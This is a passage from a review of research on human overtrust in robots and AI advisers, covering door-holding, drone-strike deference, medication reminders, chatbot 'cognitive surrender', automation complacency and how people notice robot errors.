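Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, because the robot had no way to prove that it was allowed in. This is stricter than the definition of overtrust that compares trust with actual reliability. The robot hadn't made any errors, and a person might hold a door for it out of politeness, as they would for a stranger. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. People may therefore have let the robot in as much out of habit as because of what they believed about robots.

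However, trust probably played some part. People who said they trusted autonomous systems more were also more likely to help, with a correlation of 0.38. The experiment also has an advantage over all the others here because people were deciding what to do at a real door, often the door to their own home.

### When a robot disagrees about what someone saw

People can hold a door for a robot without changing their minds. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would give up their own judgement because a robot disagreed with it.

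Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One of the pictures then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. The robot gave its view, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

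The robot could not analyse the pictures. Its software made it agree with the participant in half the rounds and disagree in the other half, regardless of whether the participant was right. The robot told participants beforehand that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs, but they did not find out during the game whether any answer was correct.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 students, and the second took place online with 423 adults in the United States.

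| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the rounds where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18.3 percentage points in the first experiment and 23.7 in the second. People almost never changed their answers in the other half of the rounds, so accuracy over the whole game fell by roughly half as much, about 9 and 12 points.

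In the second experiment, people's final answers were less accurate than a coin toss. This was possible because there were only two answers, so giving in to the robot meant switching to the other one. Someone who is right 65% of the time and always switches will be right only 35% of the time.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time. But this clue was weaker than it sounds. Suppose a student who is right in 72% of rounds is paired with a good robot that is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

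0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 ≈ 0.32

That is about four rounds in 12, compared with six for the random robot, and few people would notice the difference. Six disagreements could also mean that the participant was guessing, since a person who guesses will disagree with even a perfect robot about half the time.

Many participants seem to have leaned towards that second explanation. Their average confidence before hearing the robot was only about 55%, and the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If they believed the robot was better, it made sense to change their answers. Their error was believing it when nothing they had seen showed that the robot could do the task at all.

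They deferred selectively. In the first experiment, people who stuck to their answer after a disagreement had been about 66% confident in it, while those who switched had been about 49% confident. In both experiments, people were less likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, and people who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to switch. Holbrook's participants seem to have changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was right, whereas many of Salem's guests followed instructions they thought were odd.

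### Does the robot need to be in the room?

In Holbrook's first experiment, half the students sat two metres from a life-sized humanoid robot, and the others saw a projection of it at the same height. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference to how often they changed their answers or their decisions about firing, although students who met it in person rated it as slightly more intelligent.

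The researchers had expected a difference, partly because of an earlier experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues. Holbrook and colleagues report that its robots suggested apparently unwise actions, such as throwing books into the trash, and that people were more likely to comply when the robot was physically present than when it was on a screen.

Both results could be right. Holbrook and colleagues think their robot may have been so humanlike in both versions that physical presence added little. The task also matters. A request may be harder to refuse when the robot is standing in front of you, just as it's harder to say no to a person face to face, but being there doesn't make a robot any more likely to be right about what was in a picture. If this explains the difference, a home robot's presence would matter more when it gives instructions than when it gives information.

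The null result's margin of error is also wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction, so the experiment doesn't show that presence is irrelevant.

The second experiment compared three robots on a screen. People changed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine that didn't look human, and 65.1% with a similar machine that gave its answers only as text. A robot evidently doesn't need a face or a physical presence to persuade people to change their minds about what they saw.

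### A robot that contradicts someone's memory of their medicine

People should be surer of when they take their own medicine than of a symbol they saw for less than a second. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a family health-care robot contradicts a person's memory of such routines.

In an online study, 176 people watched a first-person video of a fictional user who comes home and talks to the robot. The robot says it is 4 pm and time for the user's medicine, but the user remembers that the medicine is due at 5 pm. The researchers then asked the viewers what they would do in the user's place.

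Of the 176, 113 (64%) said they would take the medicine at four, as the robot suggested, and 53 (30%) said they would take it at five. Afterwards, the viewers named the most likely cause of the disagreement. The four commonest answers were:

| Most likely cause | People who gave it | Would take the medicine at four |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own error | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| A clock change | 16 | 10 (63%) |
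| The robot, such as a malfunction or wrong information | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Someone else had changed the robot's information | 35 | 12 (34%) |

Seventy people blamed either the robot or somebody who had changed its information, and 28 of them (40%) would still have taken the medicine when the robot told them to. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of overtrust. It is worrying that so many would follow a robot whose information they thought was probably wrong. But suspicion did seem to matter, since the 70 were less than half as likely to follow the robot as those who blamed the user's memory.

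This comparison is harder to interpret because people chose a time before they explained the disagreement. Some may have decided to follow the robot and then blamed the user's memory to justify their choice. The amount of explanation the robot gave changed what people blamed but had no measurable effect on which time they chose.

It is also unclear whether following the robot was a mistake, since the video never shows who was right and people do forget when to take their medicine. A better argument for caution is that a pill can't be taken back once swallowed, whereas waiting until five leaves an hour to read the label or call a pharmacist. The questionnaire offered four o'clock, five o'clock, not taking the medicine, or "other", so the answers don't show how many people would have checked first, as a sensible person might in real life.

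The viewers hadn't learnt the medication schedule themselves and knew only that a character in a video remembered it. A real patient who has taken the same tablet at five for years might be much harder to persuade, but someone who has started to forget things might give in more easily.

### Reversibility, stakes and independent knowledge

The studies differ in how much of the behaviour was real. Booth's students acted at a real door without knowing about the research. Salem's participants really poured the juice, but they were in a staged home and knew that they were taking part in a study. Holbrook's participants gave real answers to a memory test about an imaginary war, and Wang's only said what they would do in somebody else's place. With that in mind, the main results look like this:

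| Study and request | Could people undo it? | What was at stake | What they knew without the robot | Went along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues: pour juice into a plant | No | A supposed friend's plant | That plants don't need juice | 68% |
| Booth and colleagues: let in a plain robot (people alone) | Only if it did no harm inside | The security of a real residence | The rules, but not the robot's purpose | 19% |
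| Booth and colleagues: let in a robot with cookies (people alone) | Only if it did no harm inside | The security of a real residence | The rules, and a false idea of its purpose | 76% |
| Holbrook and colleagues: change an identification | Yes, until they fired | Imaginary lives | A brief glimpse of a picture | 58% and 67% |
| Wang and colleagues: take medicine an hour early | No | An imaginary user's health | The user's memory, second-hand | 64% |

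We can learn little about reversibility by comparing the rows, because the studies differ in many other ways. Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Salem's participants were less willing to do things they couldn't undo. Holbrook's participants were less willing to change their answer from civilians to enemies, which pointed towards killing, than from enemies to civilians. People seem to be somewhat more careful with permanent harm, but about two-thirds of Salem's participants still poured the juice.

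This caution also depends on people realising that the harm is permanent. Putting boxes of tablets in a cupboard looks easy to undo, but a dose that someone misses while they are there is harder to put right. If people mainly resist requests that look irreversible, they may hardly resist an ordinary piece of tidying that has serious consequences.

There is much less evidence about the effect of stakes. The studies with lives or health at stake used imaginary victims, and Salem and colleagues point out that ethics boards are unlikely to approve an experiment with real danger. Booth's students faced a real but unlikely threat to the security of a residence. Whether the request seemed normal mattered more than what could go wrong. When the robot carried cookies, the share of individuals who let it in rose from 19% to 76%, although a robot with cookies can carry a bomb or a camera just as easily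 as one without.

Independent knowledge can stop a person from being persuaded by a robot, but it doesn't help much if the person does what the robot asks without being persuaded. In Holbrook's experiments, people who were surer of what they had seen were better at resisting the robot. In Wang's, people who suspected that the robot was wrong were less likely to follow it. But most of Salem's guests poured juice into a plant when the robot asked them to, even though they didn't need to be experts to know it was a bad idea.

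Some people whom home robots are meant to help will also lack that knowledge. Salem and colleagues give the example of someone with dementia whose robot malfunctions and repeatedly reminds them to take the same dose. If they can't remember taking the first dose, they may not realise the later reminders are wrong, and may take an overdose.

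## Why people keep following, and when errors do break trust

Seeing a robot fail gives people a reason to stop following it only if they were following it because they expected it to be right. People who follow a robot to save effort, or because an experimenter seems to want them to, can trust it less after a failure and still do what it says. The proposed explanations of overtrust therefore predict different responses to an error.

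### Believing that the robot knows more than it shows

People may keep following a robot after it makes a mistake because they assume it knows something they don't. A guide robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room, for example, might still have a good map of the exits. If this is why people follow, they should follow more when they think the robot is intelligent or are unsure themselves, and less when they know the answer or have watched the robot fail at the same job.

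The drone operators in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues gave in to the robot more often when they were unsure and when they thought it was intelligent. The type of question matters too. Hedrih (2023) describes an experiment in which people conformed more to an AI than to a human when counting things, and more to a human when saying what an image meant. Counting has one right answer, and most people would expect a machine to be good at it.

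Belief explains less well why people carry out odd requests. The guests who poured orange juice into a plant had little need for the robot's knowledge of houseplants, and many of them said they had simply followed instructions. In the virtual fires and shootings at UC Merced, too, how much students liked the robot mattered more than how intelligent they thought it was.

### Saving effort

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. People do this partly because checking takes effort. If this is why people follow machines, those who enjoy thinking should follow them less, and rewarding correct answers should make everyone check more.

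Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested both predictions with a chatbot. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny, as opposed to giving it one defined job, such as using a calculator for a sum. In three experiments, 1,372 participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some participants worked alone. Others could choose to consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

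In an experiment with 359 participants, people consulted a chatbot on more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, Futurism reports. So they were only slightly able to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

The 80% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got only about 46% of the questions right, so some who agreed with a faulty chatbot might have made the same error without it. The change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. According to PsyPost, accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its answers were wrong.

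Both predictions held, at least in part. People who enjoy effortful thinking rejected more of the wrong answers. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they had got it right. This improved their performance, but a faulty chatbot still made them less accurate. The result is relevant to robots because participants who had just lost money by following a wrong answer could see from the feedback that the chatbot was unreliable, and many still followed it on later questions. Since payment and feedback came together, we can't tell how much each helped.

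People who trusted AI more also deferred to it more often. This suggests that trust affects how much effort people put into checking, since checking seems like wasted work if you think the machine is almost always right.

Challenging a robot often takes effort mainly because it interrupts the task. To do so, a guest in the Robot House who is halfway through a list of instructions has to stop, question the robot and decide what to do instead. Most of the guests described acting on autopilot, which sounds more like avoiding this interruption than avoiding hard thinking.

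### Authority and responsibility

People may also obey a robot because they see it as an authority, or as speaking for whoever put it there. Some guests in the Robot House saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. If so, people will obey it less when no institution seems to back it, or when they know they are free to ignore it.

At the Harvard residences, no experimenter was visible, and few people who were alone let the plain robot in. Most did when it carried cookies from an invented delivery company. The apparent employer and errand seem to have given people some of the reassurance that a university provides in a laboratory.

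But people also follow machines that they are free to ignore. Participants in Shaw and Nave's study didn't have to consult the chatbot or agree with it. However, an experimenter had supplied it, so they may reasonably have assumed that it would work. A stronger test would use an adviser that participants chose themselves.

People may also follow a robot because they can pass responsibility to it. If it chose the exit, they can blame a wrong turn on the robot or its maker. In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues report that some participants held a household robot responsible for a fire, and they cite research in which people blamed robots more for failures when the robots were more autonomous.

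Blaming a robot afterwards doesn't show that people followed it because they could blame it. If that were why they followed, they should follow less when the decision is clearly theirs and they bear the cost of errors. Holbrook's robot told the drone operators that the decisions were theirs, and they still usually gave in when it disagreed. Shaw and Nave's paid participants bore the cost of their errors and kept making them. Neither experiment compared people who would have to answer for the outcome with people who wouldn't, so avoiding responsibility remains a plausible but almost untested explanation here. It could matter more in a hospital or care home, where staff may have to justify overruling a machine.

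### Stress and lack of time

A frightened person with seconds to act may follow whatever guidance is nearest. If this explains why people keep following robots, they should do so most in emergencies and show better judgement when they have time to think.

People can follow a faulty machine without being under pressure. The guests in the Robot House were calm, and so were most of the people who consulted the chatbot. Shaw and Nave added time pressure in their second experiment, expecting people to rely on the chatbot more when they had less time to deliberate. A correct chatbot offset some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, and a faulty one made them less accurate, much as it did without the time limit.

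Pressure doesn't guarantee that people will follow a robot either. In the online maze, participants had a 60-second countdown to a simulated death, and about half still abandoned the robot after it failed. But nobody at a computer was really afraid, so stress may still partly explain why people followed the robot in the smoke-filled office.

### Politeness, liking and an attentive robot dog

People might follow a robot to avoid offending it, as they might with a colleague. In Zhong's *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams*, the pressure to win approval and avoid punishment was weaker in teams with AI than in teams of humans, but AI and humans had about the same influence as sources of information. So politeness probably plays a smaller role when people follow machines than when they follow each other.

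Liking is different, because it can change what a person believes about a robot. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a robot dog, separating how well the dog did its job from how much attention it paid to its partner. Eighty students each searched an outdoor area with the dog for cubes that carried the key to a coded message. The student and the dog took turns. A hidden operator controlled the dog, and a researcher had warned the students that it was still in training and might make errors.

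For half the students, the dog found useful cubes. For the rest, it found only one useful cube and otherwise found nothing or the wrong ones. In each half, some students had an attentive dog, which followed them on their own turns, danced when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't. The others had a dog that kept its distance and ignored them.

The students then worked on nine puzzles, each time picking the shape that completed a pattern. The dog indicated an answer by standing next to it, and the student then chose. The dog was right on the first three puzzles, which were easy, and wrong on five of the harder ones. Students who had searched with a poor but attentive dog followed its wrong answers about as often as students who had searched with a competent one. Students whose dog had been both poor and inattentive followed it less.

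The interviews showed the same pattern:

| The dog during the search | Students who described high trust in its ability |
|---|---|
| Competent and attentive | 72% |
| Competent and inattentive | 68% |
| Poor and attentive | 68% |
| Poor and inattentive | 30% |

The students had noticed the errors: on a separate nine-point scale, they rated the competent dogs' ability at 7.0 and the poorly performing dogs' at 5.5. But when a dog was attentive to them, they interpreted its errors differently. Some inferred hidden ability, thinking that a dog that could sense their mood must be sophisticated. Others identified with the dog, and one said it had shown that "it's okay not to be perfect".

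The evidence from the students' behavior is weaker than the evidence from the trust questionnaire. With about 20 students in each group, the difference in how often students followed the two poor dogs was only just significant (p = 0.05), while the difference in questionnaire scores was much clearer (p < 0.001). Each puzzle also had only four possible answers, so some students would have chosen the dog's wrong answer without its help.

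Even the students with a competent dog had little reason to follow it, because skill at finding cubes in the bushes is almost no evidence of skill at solving abstract puzzles. Their trust therefore had low specificity in Lee and See's sense. Manor and colleagues suggest that attentive behaviour could help robots keep people's trust when they make occasional errors, for example while still learning. But it would also make people less likely to doubt a robot they should doubt.

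### Do people follow humanlike machines more?

A humanlike robot should have an advantage if liking leads to following, but studies disagree on whether it does. At UC Merced, 69% of students followed the most humanlike robot towards danger, while fewer than half followed the others. Across the four studies in *Challenging the Benefit of Anthropomorphism on Human-AI Collaboration with AI Voice Agents* (Scott-Sharoni, 2025), people preferred an AI with a humanlike voice and manner, but in most of the experiments it had less influence than a robotic-sounding one.

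In the first experiment, people answered trivia questions, learnt the agent's answer and could then change their own. They changed their answers less often when they found the agent more humanlike. The second experiment used moral problems, such as what to do when a restaurant charges you too little, and people again listened more to the robotic agent.

The third was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray. People retaliated against the humanlike agent, even when doing so lowered their own score, but not against the robotic one. The fourth put people in a simulated self-driving car. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) states that the humanlike AI was less effective across all the experiments, but Scott-Sharoni's own, more cautious summary of the driving task reports that compliance varied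 with the agent, the driving style and the situation.

Her explanation combines automation bias with the habit of treating computers as social partners. People expect machines to be objective, and a humanlike voice may also lead them to hold the agent to a higher social standard, which it fails to meet.

In a general-knowledge quiz run by Schreuter and colleagues, people changed their answers significantly more often for an assistant with a human voice than for one that used text.

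| Experiment | What people had to do | Which version they followed more |
|---|---|---|
| UC Merced's virtual emergencies | Go where a robot directs them | The most humanlike |
| Scott-Sharoni: trivia | Keep or change an answer | The one they saw as less humanlike |
| Scott-Sharoni: moral problems | Keep or change a judgement | The robotic-sounding one |
| Scott-Sharoni: driving | Comply with the car's agent | It depended on the situation |
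| Schreuter and colleagues: quiz | Keep or change an answer | Human voice over text |
| Holbrook and colleagues: drone game, online | Keep or change an identification | About the same for all |

The type of task explains some of the conflict. The students at UC Merced had to move through a building with a robot that gestured at them. Scott-Sharoni's participants mostly had to decide whether a voice's answer was better than their own. Sounding like a machine may be an advantage in that kind of task, but in an emergency, a person may care more about having company.

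The robots' histories differed too. The UC Merced guide had got lost twice and admitted it, so being likable could help people forgive its mistakes, as it could for the dog that performed poorly but was attentive. But differences in task can't fully explain the results, because Schreuter's quiz was very similar to Scott-Sharoni's trivia game. Schreuter's quiz compared a human voice with text, and people may respond more to any kind of speech.

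The evidence doesn't show that people generally obey humanlike machines either more or less than other machines. It does show that how much people like a machine is a poor guide to whether they will follow it. Georgia Tech recommends robotic agents where safety depends on compliance, such as robotic guide dogs. That advice assumes the machine is right. If people follow a robotic-sounding agent more readily, they will also follow more of its errors.

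### Severe errors and early errors

Rossi and colleagues tested whether the severity and timing of a robot's errors affect trust. They asked people online to imagine living with a robot called Jace and showed them pictures of it doing ten household tasks. Some people saw it do every task correctly, while the rest saw it get the first three and the last three wrong. Small errors included picking the wrong jigsaw piece. In the severe ones, Jace charged a phone in a toaster or brought a dishwasher tablet when the user needed paracetamol.

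Then a fire broke out in the kitchen. The 154 people in the analysis chose whether to leave it to Jace, fight it together, fight it alone, or leave with the robot and call the fire brigade. Their choices depended on how the robot had behaved earlier, and chance would produce differences this large only about one time in a thousand. People whose robot had made no errors were the most likely to leave the fire to it. Those who had seen severe errors at the beginning and the end were the most likely to say they would deal with the fire themselves.

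In that second group, though, the number of people who would leave the fire entirely to Jace was close to the study's average, even though the robot had put a phone in a toaster. Fewer people wanted to work with the robot, and more rejected it outright. Those who wouldn't trust it with the fire had good reason, since every faulty version of Jace got six tasks out of ten wrong. People probably wouldn't keep a real product that bad in their homes, so the result doesn't tell us much about a robot that makes one severe error a year.

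There is little evidence that early errors damage trust more than late ones. In the storyboard experiment, the groups that saw severe errors only early or only late did not differ noticeably from the others. The claim therefore rests mainly on a second experiment, in which six people visited the Robot House twice a week for three weeks. On either the first or the last day, the robot revealed a participant's secret to a visitor and supposedly left the gas on. Finally, an alarm sounded and the robot announced a fire in the garage.

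All three people who had seen the errors on the last day would have let the robot deal with the fire, alone or with their help, but none of the three who had seen them on the first day would have. If timing made no difference, a split this clean among six people would still occur by chance one time in ten. The result is still striking because the people willing to rely on the robot had just seen its worst behaviour, and five days of good service apparently mattered more to them.

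Earlier studies give mixed evidence on whether early or late errors damage trust more. Manor and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Howard in which errors at the start caused a lasting fall in trust. They also describe one by Desai and colleagues in which trust fell more sharply when a robot became unreliable after performing well than when it had been failing all along. A late failure may cause a bigger drop, but because trust is higher beforehand, the person can still end up trusting the robot more than someone whose robot failed early.

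### A robot that interrupts and talks nonsense

The fullest evidence that errors reduce both trust and influence comes from an experiment with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) measured people's self-reports, behavior, brain activity and levels of the hormone oxytocin.

In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Half of them met an expressive version that made eye contact, gestured and nodded, while the other half met one that said the same words but stayed still.

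Each man had three sessions with the robot Pepper, each beginning with small talk. He then imagined being stranded on an island and chose one of three items to help him survive, and Pepper argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change his ranking. Pepper made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, went off topic and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

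Reported trust fell sharply with both versions, and Pepper's influence on the men's choices fell by more than half. Accounts differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive robot fell faster and more steeply. But four members of the team, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), write in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors damaged both trust and the robot's influence whether or not it was expressive. They explain that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors.

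Drexel's account partly reconciles the two. Men whose trust in the expressive robot fell further were less influenced by it. Trust and behaviour were less closely linked with the still robot. Men with higher oxytocin during the expressive robot's errors also trusted it less, although the hormone is usually associated with bonding. The researchers think oxytocin may act as a warning signal here, but the links they propose from brain to hormone to trust to behaviour come from exploratory analyses.

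The experiment has other limits. All the participants were men, and the errors came in the last session, when some of them may have been tired or bored. Checks with a different order pointed in the same direction but supported the hormone pattern only weakly. The tasks also had no real stakes, and a ranking of paintings has no right answer.

A bigger problem for studying overtrust is that the errors made the advice itself worse. People who ignored an illogical argument may have been judging the argument rather than the robot. To test whether they had stopped trusting the robot, the study would have needed to follow the errors with good advice and check whether people still took it. Most people who followed faulty robots in other studies had no warning signs like stammering or a sudden change of subject, for example when a guide robot pointed them to a dead end.

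Drexel's account concludes that no amount of charm could make up for Pepper's errors, whereas attentiveness seems to have made up for the robot dog's. The kind of error may explain the difference. The dog failed at the search but remained good company. Pepper's errors were mostly bad manners, so it lost its charm along with its competence. The men had also seen Pepper behave better in two earlier sessions, while each student met only one kind of dog. If this is right, a robot that fails quietly and stays pleasant will keep more trust than one that fails rudely.

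### Does it matter whether the machine has a body?

People who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot followed about four in five of its wrong answers, even though it had no face, arms or voice. In Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, Orland gives the figure for all three experiments as 73.2%. The drone operators in Holbrook's research changed their minds in 58% to 67% of disagreements with a robot.

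The drone operators had already committed to an answer before the robot disagreed, whereas someone who consults a chatbot may not have one yet. The people who asked for help were also self-selected, since those who felt sure or distrusted AI could choose not to use it. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't show that chatbots are more persuasive than robots.

The comparison does show that a machine doesn't need a body for people to accept its errors. Tests that varied the body but kept the task constant also suggest this. Whether the robot was in the room or projected on a screen made no detectable difference to Holbrook's students. Rossi and colleagues cite a six-week study in which people's trust didn't depend on whether they met a small humanoid robot or a picture of it on a tablet.

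A robot's body may make its requests harder to refuse. It also lets the robot's errors take effect even if the user does nothing. A robot can misunderstand a user's request and carry it out while the user is still deciding what to do, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer stays on the screen until somebody uses it.

### When trust falls but reliance does not

A simple rule can show how a person's trust can fall without changing what they do. Suppose someone keeps relying on a robot as long as

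chance that the robot gets it right + allowance for the trouble of opting out > chance of success without it

The allowance is how much lower a chance of success a person would accept to avoid the effort, awkwardness or delay of doing without the robot. For example, a man might be 99% sure that he could clear his own table properly, but accept a chance of success 12 percentage points lower to avoid getting up. He will leave the job to the robot as long as he thinks it is more than 87% likely to get it right. An error that lowers his estimate from 97% to 90% reduces his trust, but he still lets the robot clear the table. He would clear it himself after a worse error that lowered his estimate to 80%.

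Errors should therefore have the least effect on reliance when the alternative looks poor. The people in the smoke-filled office had reason to doubt the way they had come in. Participants in the emergency version of the maze knew that going alone gave them about an even chance, and the robot's failure led about half of them to stop relying on it. Jace's users could fight the fire themselves or call the fire brigade, so they also had alternatives.

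People are also more likely to keep following a robot when opting out has serious downsides. Wanting to save effort, defer to an authority or be polite adds to this tendency, and seeing the robot fail does little to weaken these motives. In the money version of the maze, reported trust halved, but most people used the robot again, many of them out of curiosity. A failure may even give curious people more reason to follow the robot, because they want to see what it will do next.

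To break trust, an error must also seem relevant to the current task. Someone who judges each of a robot's skills separately may stop trusting its driving but still trust its choice of exit. And if a new error looks like good work, the person's only reason to suspect it is their memory of the earlier one. A chatbot's confident wrong answer gives no sign that it is wrong, whereas Pepper's listeners could hear that its reasons made no sense.

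Even when people rely on a robot as much as before, lower trust can be useful if it makes them watch the robot more closely. One student said he had to double-check even the competent dog. But these experiments mostly recorded whether people followed the robot and rarely whether they checked it, so they give little evidence of whether the man who stays in his chair after the robot's first error is watching the tablets or reading his newspaper.

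## Whether people notice and stop a robot that pursues the wrong goal

While the robot carries his tablets to the cupboard, the man at the supper table can still prevent the harm, but he has to get through four steps. He must see that something is off, recognise that the robot has the wrong goal, decide to step in, and act in time. His catch rate for such errors is the product of his chances at each step, given that he has got through the ones before:

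catch rate = P(sees) × P(recognises) × P(steps in) × P(acts in time)

If each chance is 90%, he catches about 66% of the errors. If overtrust lowers each chance to 80%, he catches only about 41%, so the share of errors he misses, which add to the harm rate, rises from 34% to 59%.

No experiment appears to have directly measured how often people stop a robot that has inferred the wrong goal. Such an experiment would need to have people give a robot ordinary requests, make the robot misread some of them, and count how many errors people stopped before any damage was done. Existing studies cover noticing and stopping errors separately, and most of their participants were operators, video viewers or people who knew that errors were coming.

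### Seeing that something is off

People watch a machine less closely when it performs steadily and they have something else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence of how this affects performance. Forty people used a desktop flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to spot any it missed.

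For some participants, the software's detection rate stayed constant, at either a low or a high level. For the others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at noticing its failures. Some of them had software that was steadily poor, so consistent performance may be enough to make people stop watching a machine, even if it isn't very good.

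When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the software was. This matters for home robots because people usually want a robot so that they can do something else. The man at the table might notice every error if he only watched the robot, but then having it clear the table would save him little effort.

Psychologists call insufficient monitoring of a machine complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains that when several tasks compete for people's attention, they give less of it to the task that a machine seems to be handling well. The review links complacency to automation bias, which leads people to miss problems that a machine hasn't flagged and to follow its wrong advice. Both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice doesn't fix it.

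Looking away from a robot while it works is often reasonable. If a robot tidies for half an hour a day and makes one error a month, its user would have to watch for about 15 hours to catch that error. Few people would do this to keep a cushion out of the wrong room. It might be worth it to avoid missing a heart tablet, but the user doesn't know beforehand which kind of error is coming.

Complacency also depends on how much of the job the machine does. Jamieson and Skraaning, who are sceptical about applying such research to complex workplaces, discuss a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared lower and higher degrees of automation, which ranged from software that only gathers or analyses information to software that also chooses and carries out actions.

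More automation was associated with better performance while it worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be perfect) and with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). In six experiments that compared software for analysing information with software that also chose actions, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90, though the second figure seems to come from only two of them. A robot that works out what its user wants and then does it is at the highly automated end of this scale.

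In one experiment, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people use a simulated robotic arm. With more automation, people did routine work better and found it less demanding, but they knew less about what was going on.

However, the breakdowns in the meta-analysis involved automation that stopped working altogether, so people knew they had to take over. Their performance shows how well prepared they were, but not whether they would notice a machine that keeps running smoothly toward the wrong goal. The meta-analysis also looked at people's awareness of the situation, including whether they detected wrong advice. The average correlation between automation and awareness was −0.29, only just statistically significant, and four of the 11 experiments found no effect.

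### Mistaking the wrong goal for good work

The man might watch the robot closely and still not realise that anything is wrong. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, compared how people judge slips, lapses and mistakes. They preregistered their hypotheses and main statistical tests, then showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a disposable water bottle in a bin.

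Each participant started with $10. Before each of three videos, they bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. Violette and colleagues combined the two answers into a score for the robot's perceived reliability, from −5 for someone very confident in the coin to 5 for someone very confident in the robot.

The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed by a success. The other two videos always showed the robot succeeding. The table gives the average change in the robot's score after the first video:

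| What the robot did in the first video | Type of failure | Change if the video ended there | Change if the robot then binned the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds, then moved back | Lapse | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | Mistake | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | Mistake | −0.67 | +0.61 |
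| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | Mistake | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Binned the bottle straight away | None | n/a | +1.31 |

The slip and the lapse lowered the robot's score most, while throwing away the thermos did not measurably lower it. The evidence that the five failures differ is fairly weak. Chance alone would produce differences this large about 3% of the time, but the planned correction for running three tests raises that figure to 6.8%, above the 5% threshold that Violette and colleagues had set for strong evidence. The gap between the slip and the thermos is probably real, since it is nearly three times its standard error, but the gap between the slip and the marker is half as big and might be due to chance.

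Earlier research is also mixed. Violette and colleagues cite one experiment in which slips and mistakes had the same effect on trust in a robot, and another in which the two differed only in how they affected the robot's perceived benevolence.

Of the people whose video ended with the thermos in the bin, 42%, or about 11 of 26, said that the robot had successfully binned the bottle, which was still on the table. They said this even though they had money at stake and had just read what the robot was meant to do. Some of them may have confused the two objects on a small screen, because a thermos looks quite like a bottle. The man at the table is unlikely to make a similar mistake with a box of tablets and a plate.

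When the robot threw away a stapler, few people thought it had succeeded, yet its score barely fell. Only three of the 30 people who saw this failure gave it as a reason for their next bet, compared with 14 of the 30 who saw the slip. One participant was unsure that the robot would pick the right item next time, but wrote, "I know it is capable". So people can recognise a mistake and still not count it against the robot, because it has shown that it can grip, lift and place things.

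Violette and colleagues suggest several reasons why the marker did more damage than the other two mistakes. A thermos resembles a bottle more than a marker does. The thermos and stapler also ended up in the right place, so people may have given the robot partial credit. Some people who saw the marker go into the mug thought the robot was disobeying rather than failing.

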